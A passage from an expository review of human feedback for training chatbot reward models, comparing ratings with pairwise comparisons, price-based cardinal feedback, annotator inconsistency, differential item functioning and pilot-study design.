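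So each evaluation format favoured the model trained on that format. The human ratings support this only weakly, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions could easily be due to chance. The pattern was clearer in a repeat with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. When the evaluation used ratings, the ratings-trained version won 47.7% of the time and the comparison-trained version 42.0%. When it used comparisons, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%.

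The training method may explain this result, since the researchers used squared error for ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons. To check, they converted the ratings to comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss. Evaluation in each format still favoured the model trained on that format, so the feedback itself seems to be the cause. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo both supplied the training data and acted as judge, so any quirk in how it scores or compares answers could have affected both. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same judge in the same format may be measuring how well the model has learned that judge's quirks.

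### Why the order can reverse

Psychologists found such reversals decades ago. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with similar expected winnings. One bet had a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, since both are amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

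Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked all participants how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary and varied only whether they saw one dictionary or two. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 on average for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger dictionary and $24 for the smaller one.

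Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody can see that a cover is torn. When people compare dictionaries side by side, they can easily judge the number of entries and give it more weight.

The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose one answer gives a dose of 400 milligrams and another gives 4,000. An annotator who reads only the second may not notice anything wrong, but one who reads both will see that the doses can't both be right. A rude tone is obvious in a single answer. So if the answer with the right dose is rude and the other is polite, annotators might rate the polite one higher when they see each answer separately, but prefer the rude one when they compare the two.

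Switching from ratings to comparisons usually changes both the kind of response and the number of answers on the screen, the two things these psychologists varied. Bansal and colleagues tried a format in between, in which the judge saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. The order from these scores was inconsistent with the order from separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate as for ordinary comparisons. Seeing the answers together may therefore matter more than whether the judge responds with a number or a choice, though noise in the ratings could produce the same figure.

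Noise causes reversals in no particular direction, whereas the psychological account predicts that one quality will tend to win in comparisons and another in ratings. Bansal and colleagues offer only individual examples of that pattern. In one, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling". One answer was a short question with no blank, and the other a rambling story about two people sharing an orange. The people who rated each answer separately checked it against the instructions, and they gave the short question 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the story, and one of them called the short question "kind of boring in comparison".

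This fits the theory, but one example can't establish a pattern. According to the paper's abstract, comparisons favour accuracy and ratings favour dense answers, roughly the reverse of what happened here.

### Tests with the same judges in both formats

The dataset HelpSteer2-Preference comes closer to a fair test with human annotators. Wang and colleagues showed annotators a prompt with two answers and had them rate each one, then say which was better and by how much. The two formats agreed far more closely than in the earlier study. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. When the two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

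This dataset was likely to show higher agreement because the annotators had both answers in front of them while rating, and a person who has just given scores of 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the answer that got the 2. The researchers also averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. The result shows that ratings and comparisons can agree when people see the same things for both and the researchers remove much of the noise, but not that ratings of answers shown alone would match comparisons.

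Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. A standard Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5%, but this rose to 92.7% when the researchers multiplied the loss for each comparison by the stated strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". With this weighting, the choice of format made almost no difference. The earlier study's results suggested that the comparison-trained model should have an advantage on RewardBench, which is itself a test by comparison, but it had none. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons scored highest, at 93.7%.

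A more recent test with human experts used paintings instead of text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types. Each expert rated every painting of one type from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The advantage of comparisons tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

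The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, so the comparisons should have had some advantage. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Part of the explanation must be that a five-point scale can't separate fifty paintings. But the comparisons only put the paintings in order and didn't place them on the scale from 1 to 5, so the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. Without those fixed points, the results of two standard ways of turning comparisons into scores differed noticeably more.

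However, higher agreement doesn't mean the judges are right, because they may share a bias. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using four open language models as judges. After each model had judged pairs of answers to general chatbot questions, they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. In comparisons, the judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When it scored the answers separately, the order flipped only about 9% of the time.

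They also tried pairs in which both answers followed the same formatting instructions, and told the judges to consider only whether the answers followed them. The correct result was a tie, even though one answer had a more appealing style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, when they scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared them directly.

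A judge that gave every answer a 5 would also resist flattery, so these results alone don't show that scores are more accurate. Tripathi and colleagues therefore made some answers break one, two or all three of their formatting instructions and rewrote those answers in an assertive style. Scoring answers separately still identified the better one about as well as before, but comparing them became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. All four judges date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

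*Who can we trust?* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier research in which AI judges' comparisons were more stable than their scores and closer to human judgement. Both findings could be right. Putting two answers side by side makes their differences easier to notice, including differences the developer doesn't care about. Comparisons should therefore help when the answers differ mainly in quality, but they can make judgements worse when the answers differ mainly in style and the task is to check whether they are factually correct or follow instructions.

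Similar experiments with people judging chatbot answers would be valuable, and suitable data is starting to appear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 31,250 human annotations of open-ended answers, including both ratings and comparisons, with 25 people rating each answer. With that many ratings, researchers can estimate how much people disagree within one format before attributing the remaining disagreement to the difference between formats.

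### Can the order alone be enough?

Comparisons of two answers to the same prompt provide ordinal data, which show which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that even if every comparison is correct, a developer also needs cardinal data, which show how much better the answer is, to choose the best model.

Training affects many prompts at once, so a model may improve on one prompt and get worse on another. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the right dose for a child's medicine and writes a clumsy birthday poem. Model B gets the dose wrong and writes a graceful poem.

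1. One developer values the correct dose at 100 and the better poem at 1, and so prefers model A.
2. Another developer runs a poetry site where nobody asks about medicine. This developer values the dose at 1 and the poem at 100, and so prefers model B.
3. Both developers agree that the correct dose is better than the wrong one and that the graceful poem is better than the clumsy one. They therefore give identical answers to every comparison within a prompt.
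4. A training algorithm that sees only those comparisons receives the same data from both developers, so it has to choose the same model for both.
5. Whichever model it chooses, it is wrong for one of them.

So no algorithm can find the preferred model in every case from this kind of data. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well. In Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt example, one model fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other makes two improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, even though the first is far more valuable.

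The proof is valid, but its practical importance depends on whether training involves such trade-offs. If one available model were best on every prompt, the order would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run and found the loss rose on 27% of the prompts while the average loss fell. This suggests the model got worse on some prompts as it improved on others, although a higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer.

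The Bradley–Terry model fits a larger gap between two answers when 95% of people choose one than when 60% do, so a defender of the model could argue that comparisons do contain information about size. Whitfill and Slocum answer that this percentage measures how obvious a difference is, which isn't the same as how much it matters. Nearly everybody would choose an answer without a glaring spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everybody would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would assign both pairs a similar gap. Most pairs also get only one judgement, so the percentage usually isn't available.

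The proof rules out relying on the usual comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but a developer could also ask people to compare improvements across prompts, such as "Would you rather fix the dose or the poem?" The two developers in the example would answer that question differently, so a developer can avoid the problem without asking anyone for numerical ratings.

### Putting a price on an improvement

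Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If w is the price for moving from answer A to answer B, they fit the reward with

loss = (r(x, B) − r(x, A) − w)²

If an annotator would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the reward gaps are 5 and 1. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to an ordinary five-point scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a score of 5 doesn't necessarily mean five times the quality of a score of 1.

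Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs from Anthropic's data and from Arena. They reported that adding a price took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. The prices were hypothetical. In a pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and the better one was more formal and informative.

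The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model they preferred overall. Standard DPO chose the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and a version of DPO that used prices chose it in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with prices was right 92% of the time and standard DPO 33%. Both could be right if the annotator had no preference. This is good evidence that prices can capture trade-offs that a count of wins misses. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

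A second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people. The model supplied exact reward gaps for one version of training and only the winner of each comparison for the other. Training with exact gaps achieved 50% higher average reward. This shows how useful perfect cardinal data would be, but not whether people can provide it.

The third experiment used the human prices to train a chatbot. On held-out pairs, training with prices and standard DPO favoured the better answer about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with higher prices, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The version with prices did slightly better on differences of substance, while standard DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. This pattern is consistent with prices directing training towards what matters. But the results also depended heavily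 on the penalty for departing from the starting model. Under a weaker penalty, the unweighted figures were 65% with prices and 50% without, and under a stronger one both were 34%.

The main objection to cardinal feedback is that people may not use numbers consistently, and researchers have long avoided it for that reason. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by the spread of those prices, so that people who habitually name large amounts don't dominate. This can't correct for inconsistency within one annotator, who might offer $5 to correct a comma one day and $5 to correct a dose the next. On a small set of shared examples, the annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time. That rate is ordinary for preference data, but it is weak evidence about whether their amounts were consistent.

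In older psychology research, Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals when people named prices. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the simplest form of this problem by having annotators rank the two answers before putting a price on the difference. The price then can't contradict the choice within a pair, but it can still misstate how one improvement compares with another, which is the information the method needs.

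The proof is also about the developer's preferences, but the prices come from annotators, whose trade-offs may differ. A healthy annotator might pay very little for better advice about a rare disease that the developer considers essential. In Coyne's terms, the annotators' role here is extension, so their instructions should explain what the developer wants them to value.

### Which format suits which task

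Comparisons are the better choice when a developer needs to rank answers to the same prompt, particularly if the answers are close in quality. Much of chatbot training involves this kind of ranking. Song describes group relative policy optimization, a popular method that makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Such training doesn't require a judgment of whether the group as a whole is good or bad.

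Ratings are the better choice when deciding about a single answer, such as whether it is good enough to keep as a training example or safe enough to show to a user. Wang and colleagues note that scores from their ratings-trained model usually stayed between 0 and 4 and kept their meaning, with 4 for a perfectly helpful answer. The rewards from their best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test answers and had no fixed zero from which to set a threshold.

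Separate ratings also seem safer for requirements that a judge can check one answer at a time, such as whether a summary has three paragraphs. The evidence for this is strongest with AI judges. For factual errors, the choice depends on whether the judge knows the subject. A knowledgeable judge can check each answer separately without being distracted by style. Other judges may notice an error only when a second answer disagrees, for example by giving a different dose of a drug, though showing them a reliable reference would be even better.

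When some prompts matter much more than others, neither an ordinary rating nor a simple choice of winner is enough. The developer should at least keep the strength of each comparison, which annotators often provide already, and could also ask for prices or for comparisons between improvements on a sample of prompts. Before using prices, the developer should test them on repeated questions to see whether the same annotator gives similar amounts twice.

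It makes sense for a developer to run part of the final evaluation in the format not used for training. Most users read one answer at a time, so a model that wins side-by-side comparisons but gets no better ratings when its answers are judged alone may have improved in ways users won't notice.

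## Testing whether answers can be pooled

Before paying for a full dataset, a developer can check many of the assumptions behind pooling with a pilot study in which people judge some items more than once, with one thing changed each time. If their answers change too, the developer learns what the answers depend on.

### Five checks

| Check | What changed answers suggest |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same item after a delay | The person has no settled view or wasn't paying attention |
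| Reword the item without changing its meaning | The answer depends on surface wording |
| Swap the order of two replies | The person favours a position on the screen, often from low effort |
| Ask about the same items in a second format | The format affects which reply comes out ahead |
| Give shared items to every group of annotators | The groups apply different standards or read the question differently |

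A repeat test works best when it changes one thing at a time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat was within one point of the first rating. If the ratings had changed, the researchers couldn't have separated the effects of time and order. Agreement within one point is also an easy standard to meet on a five-point scale, since two different annotators came that close in about 80% of cases.

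Preferences between chatbot replies seem less steady. In the three-day repeats from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same reply only 68% of the time overall. The figure is rough because only ten people took part, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume repeat answers will match.

Repeating a question is a better test of whether an annotator has a settled preference than asking for an explanation. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of replies and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. A sensible-looking justification is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference, though it isn't evidence against one either, because the same people might have made the same choice if asked again.

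### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of answer and apply this scheme to 44 cases in which one person gave the same chatbot reply clearly different scores.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested response | Cases |
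|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement the person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A slip or a misunderstanding of the task | Fix the form or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be forming | Use it for training | 1 |

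The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. They had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Constructed preferences contain more information than non-attitudes. An annotator may see a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model as balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday. Both reactions reveal something about what the annotator cares about, but neither is a fixed score that existed before the annotator was asked.

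A genuine preference should persist over time, survive rewording, fit with the person's related views and predict what they do. The single case in the table failed the first of these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues still called it genuine because the topic was political and both scores, 63 and 85, were moderate.

### How common inconsistency is

Their data came from two existing projects. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the replies with a slider from 1 to 100, without seeing the number. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of the same 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

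Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to have people score the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

These percentages are hard to interpret, because similar prompts aren't repeated items. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply. In the others, the person had scored two different replies and may have liked one better. Such gaps are normal in PRISM, where a participant's scores within one conversation typically spanned 52 points (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026). Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a robustness check with the same cutoff for similar prompts. Of the 43,933 pairs it covered,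 54.9% were inconsistent, presumably because it included many more pairs of different replies.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them, so two similar prompts may differ in harm by design. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differed in harm. On those four pairs, 106 ratings moved by more than 15 points in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues expected. Their detailed analysis counts these 106 answers as consistent, but the same answers make up 44% of the 240 inconsistencies.

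The other three pairs give a fairer estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each pair to be equivalent, yet 29% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 15 points between them, including 17% that differed by more than 30. This is still substantial inconsistency, but the estimate rests on three pairs and one team's view of what counts as equivalent.

In one of those pairs, two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average barely moved, from 48 to 49. In another, two requests to tamper with a nuclear reactor, 24% changed by that much and the average fell from 80 to 65. Averaging over many annotators would remove the first kind of inconsistency but not the second. The second may not be inconsistency, though, because in one prompt the operator was told to ignore alarms, while the other was about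 maximising power, which some people could reasonably find less sinister.

The 15-point threshold is also a choice, equal to about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores. In a wider set of PluriHarms pairs, 37% were inconsistent under the 15-point threshold, but only 15% were inconsistent under a threshold of two standard deviations of each annotator's own differences.

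### The 44 repeated replies

In each of the 44 cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were the same, so the scores being compared were for identical items. In one case, a participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". But Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so the 57% that were non-attitudes (25 of 44) is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Estimating that would also require counting the identical replies that received similar scores.

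The scores may not have come from separate occasions either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies from one model side by side, and these could be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing money. A participant is unlikely to have received exactly that reply in two separate conversations, and more likely to have scored two copies of it within seconds. Four of the nine examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, so those participants may have scored one copy and mistakenly left the other slider near the middle, rather than changed their minds.

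The labels also depend on judgement. To identify a non-attitude, the researchers asked whether they could imagine any plausible preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They present this as evidence that the categories capture something real, but the result nearly follows from their rule. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe the annotator's thinking directly.

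### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency ratio. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rating. Annotators with ratios above the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't random noise, because the less consistent annotators tended to judge more permissively.

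However, the ratio is based on ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose one annotator gives 80 to every prompt about self-harm, while another gives 10 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for methods. The second annotator has higher variance within the theme, despite applying a sensible rule every time. PluriHarms deliberately includes milder and more harmful prompts on each topic, so an annotator with a high ratio may be judging the request itself instead of its topic. This could also explain why annotators with high ratios give lower ratings on average, since they wouldn't rate a harmless question as harmful because its subject is disturbing.

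The consequences are also smaller than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by 13 points, but 13 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The abstract also gives 18.6% as the share of majority labels that flip when the inconsistent annotators are removed. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. Removing a random half of the annotators would be a useful control, because majorities of five will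 change on some close prompts whoever is in the pool.

Filtering out annotators can change labels without necessarily improving them. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, removing the more permissive half could make the labels less accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

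Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Its average reward gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 33%. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real inconsistency is more likely on close pairs, so it could do more damage than its overall rate suggests, and a developer who checks only accuracy might not notice.

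### Noise, averaging and inattention

Statisticians already have models for unreliable annotators. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, for example, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these methods but argue that the four kinds of answer need different treatment. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a noise model can use, but an annotator with no view has no preference to estimate. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't account for errors that lean towards permissive ratings.

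The first argument is stronger than the second, because a model could give lenient annotators their own baseline. But fitting any such model requires telling a lenient annotator from an erratic one, which is usually impossible with only one judgement per item. Repeated items make it possible, so a developer who plans to use a richer noise model has more reason to run a pilot.

Another objection is that inconsistencies average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, provides evidence for this. When the researchers split their human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each, the split-half reliability was about 0.97, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Individual noise clearly cancelled out. But each random half contains the same mixture of people, so a stable result doesn't show that they all answered the same question.

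Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed a check. The remaining 100 rated clearly harmful test prompts 92 on average and harmless ones 7, so they weren't clicking at random. Still, someone can pass three checks and lose concentration elsewhere in a list of 150 prompts. Inattention probably explains some of the 44 PRISM cases too, including a score of 91 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message.

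Whatever the cause, a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different sorts of people, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio.

### Consistent answers to different questions

Annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but differently from one another will pass all of these consistency checks, because each annotator keeps giving the same answers. The question they are answering lacks measurement invariance, the psychologists' term for measuring the same construct in the same way for every group.

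Developers can test whether answers can be pooled by looking for differential item functioning (DIF), which is one of several possible methods. The developer matches people from different groups on their overall tendency, then compares their answers to a single item. In an exam, this means checking whether boys and girls with the same total score do equally well on question 7. For chatbot feedback, the total could be the number of replies each annotator called helpful, out of a set that everyone rated.

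Suppose 200 counsellors and 200 benefits advisers judge replies to people who have lost their jobs. The developer uses their judgments of 20 shared replies to divide them into strict and lenient annotators, then looks at two more replies. The percentages show what share of annotators called each reply helpful.

| Reply | Annotators | Counsellors | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to claim benefits | Strict | 30% of 150 | 30% of 50 |
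| | Lenient | 70% of 50 | 70% of 150 |
| | **All** | **40%** | **60%** |
| Offers comfort but no information | Strict | 40% of 150 | 20% of 50 |
| | Lenient | 80% of 50 | 60% of 150 |
| | **All** | **50%** | **50%** |

The overall percentages are misleading for both replies. They differ between the groups for the first reply only because more of the counsellors are strict. Among equally strict annotators, the counsellors are 20 percentage points more likely than the advisers to call the second reply helpful, although the overall percentages suggest that the groups agree. In both rows, the counsellors' odds of calling it helpful are 2.7 times the advisers'. Only the second reply shows DIF.

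With real data, a developer would use finer groups or a regression such as

log-odds of "helpful" = a + b × total + c × group + d × total × group

Here group is 0 for advisers and 1 for counsellors. If d is zero, c is the difference between the groups, and it is the same for strict and lenient annotators. Otherwise the difference depends on how lenient they are. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) explains that the regression can detect both patterns, whereas the older Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines odds ratios across matched groups, mainly detects the constant one. In that study the older test also gave no result for about 32% of item-language combinations, because some matched groups were too small or empty.

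DIF analysis depends on the shared replies used for matching. If half of them offer comfort, the difference in interpretation will affect the total as well, and matching will hide part of the difference the developer is looking for. These anchor items should therefore be ones the groups are likely to understand in the same way. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used 63 anchors to test 187 translated maths problems, with AI models as the test-takers. Depending on the language, between 34% and 63% of the problems showed DIF relative to English. Since even maths problems change this much in translation, there is at least as much reason to suspect that a word like "helpful" does too.

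Ghafouri and colleagues recommend DIF analysis but didn't carry it out. It can detect a difference between groups, but not whether they understand the word differently or value different things. Interviewing 10 to 20 annotators, which Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest, is a cheap way to find out.

### Planning the pilot

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection about cost by offering options at different prices. In their example, a project with 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each costs $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Adding reworded items raises the extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study with DIF analysis and interviews raises it to 50% or more. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't just remember their first answer.

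The number of repeats depends on how precise the answer has to be. Call it a reversal when somebody prefers A the first time and B the second. To estimate a reversal rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 pairs, each judged twice. If the true rate is 32%, the same 384 pairs give a margin of 4.7 points.

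The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but repeats from one person tend to resemble each other. With k repeats per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.1, 24 annotators with 16 repeats each give a margin of 4.7 points, while 96 annotators with 4 each give 3.4, so it is better to spread the repeats over many people.

That conflicts with using repeats to identify unreliable individuals, for which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even with 20 repeats, an annotator who reverses their answer on 2 could have a true reversal rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%, so a developer should be cautious about excluding people on this basis.

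Reversals between formats need a baseline. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 of the original PRISM participants rate and rank the same four chatbot conversations. The conversation with the highest rating was also first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time. That looks like a strong effect of format, but nobody ranked the same conversations twice, so ordinary inconsistency might explain much of it. (Participants' general views seemed much steadier. When they saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although seeing one's own words probably encourages agreement.)

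The right baseline is the average of the reversal rates within the two formats. Suppose somebody picks A over B with probability p in a comparison, and gives A the higher rating with probability q. Leaving ties aside, and assuming that the delay makes the answers independent, the reversal rates are:

- comparison repeated: 2p(1 − p)
- ratings repeated: 2q(1 − q)
- one of each: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

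Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², which is zero only when the format makes no difference. Suppose a pilot finds reversal rates of 10% for repeated comparisons, 20% for repeated ratings and 24% between formats. Noise accounts for 15 of the 24 points, the average of the first two rates. The remaining 9 points correspond to a typical difference between p and q of √0.09, or 30 percentage points, which is large. If the rate between formats had been 15%, there would have been no sign of a format effect, even though 15% is higher than the rate for repeated comparisons.

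A developer hoping to pool comparisons and ratings from the counsellors and advisers could recruit 48 of each and hold two sessions a week apart:

1. Each annotator compares the same 4 pairs of replies in both sessions, with the order reversed for half of the repeats.
2. Each rates the replies in 4 other pairs in both sessions.
3. Each judges 4 further pairs by comparison in one session and by rating in the other.
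4. Everybody says whether each of the same 20 or more replies is helpful, and for a few of them answers a reworded version in the second session.

Steps 1 to 3 each produce 384 repeated pairs. Ignoring correlation within annotators, the 9-point excess in the example would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be distinguished from zero. The comparison between professions would be much less precise. With 48 people in each group, a difference on a single reply would have a margin of about 20 points, so the pilot could detect only large differences in interpretation. With 200 in each group, the margin would fall to about 10 points.

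The developer should decide beforehand how to respond to each result. If people often reverse their answers on greetings and other trivial replies, the developer can drop those items or add a "can't judge" option to the form. If the professions differ on comforting replies, the developer should replace "helpful" with narrower questions and test those. If reversals between formats clearly exceed the baseline, the developer shouldn't convert the ratings to comparisons and pool them, because the two formats need different observation models.

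## Modelling how each kind of feedback arises

A developer who can't convert ratings into comparisons can still learn from both, as long as each has its own observation model, which describes how an answer's quality leads a person to a particular number, click or correction. Much of the theory comes from robotics, where people push robots, switch them off and show them what to do, but most of it carries over to chatbots.

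### Feedback as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of feedback as a choice that roughly maximises the reward. To apply their model, a developer has to specify

- the options, meaning everything the person could have done;
- a grounding ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for; and
- the rationality coefficient β.

The grounding is necessary because the reward measures how good the robot's behaviour is, not how good a person's shove is. The probability that the person picks option c is then

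P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′, including c. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. To justify the exponential form, Jeon and colleagues suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula gives the most random one, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

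| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs shown | The outputs themselves |
| Demonstration | Every output the person could have produced | The outputs themselves |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The original behaviour with that change |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping there or carrying on as planned |

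In a comparison, the developer knows the options because they were on the screen. For a demonstration, the developer has to guess them, and the guess affects how strong the demonstration is as evidence. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an answer has a reward of 1.5 or 0, and β is 1. The answer has an 82% chance of beating another with a reward of 0 if its own reward is 1.5, and a 50% chance if its own reward is 0. A win therefore favours 1.5 by 1.64 to 1. Now suppose a person wrote the answer as a demonstration and could have written nine others, all with a reward of 0. The chance that the person would write this answer is 33% if its reward is 1.5 and 10% if it is 0. Because the person passed over more alternatives, the demonstration is stronger evidence than the win, favouring 1.5 by 3.3 to 1.

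Some developers avoid guessing by choosing the alternatives themselves. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trains on each demonstration as though it had won a comparison with random behaviour. In principle this reveals little about fine differences in quality, since almost anything beats random behaviour. But in the paper's simulations, it worked better than using other imperfect behaviour as the alternative.

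Corrections need a more elaborate grounding. Somebody who pushes a robot arm moves it at one moment but presumably wants the rest of the movement to change too. Jeon and colleagues describe a grounding that bends the planned path smoothly so that it passes through the new point. A simpler approach treats the corrected version as the winner of a comparison with the original.

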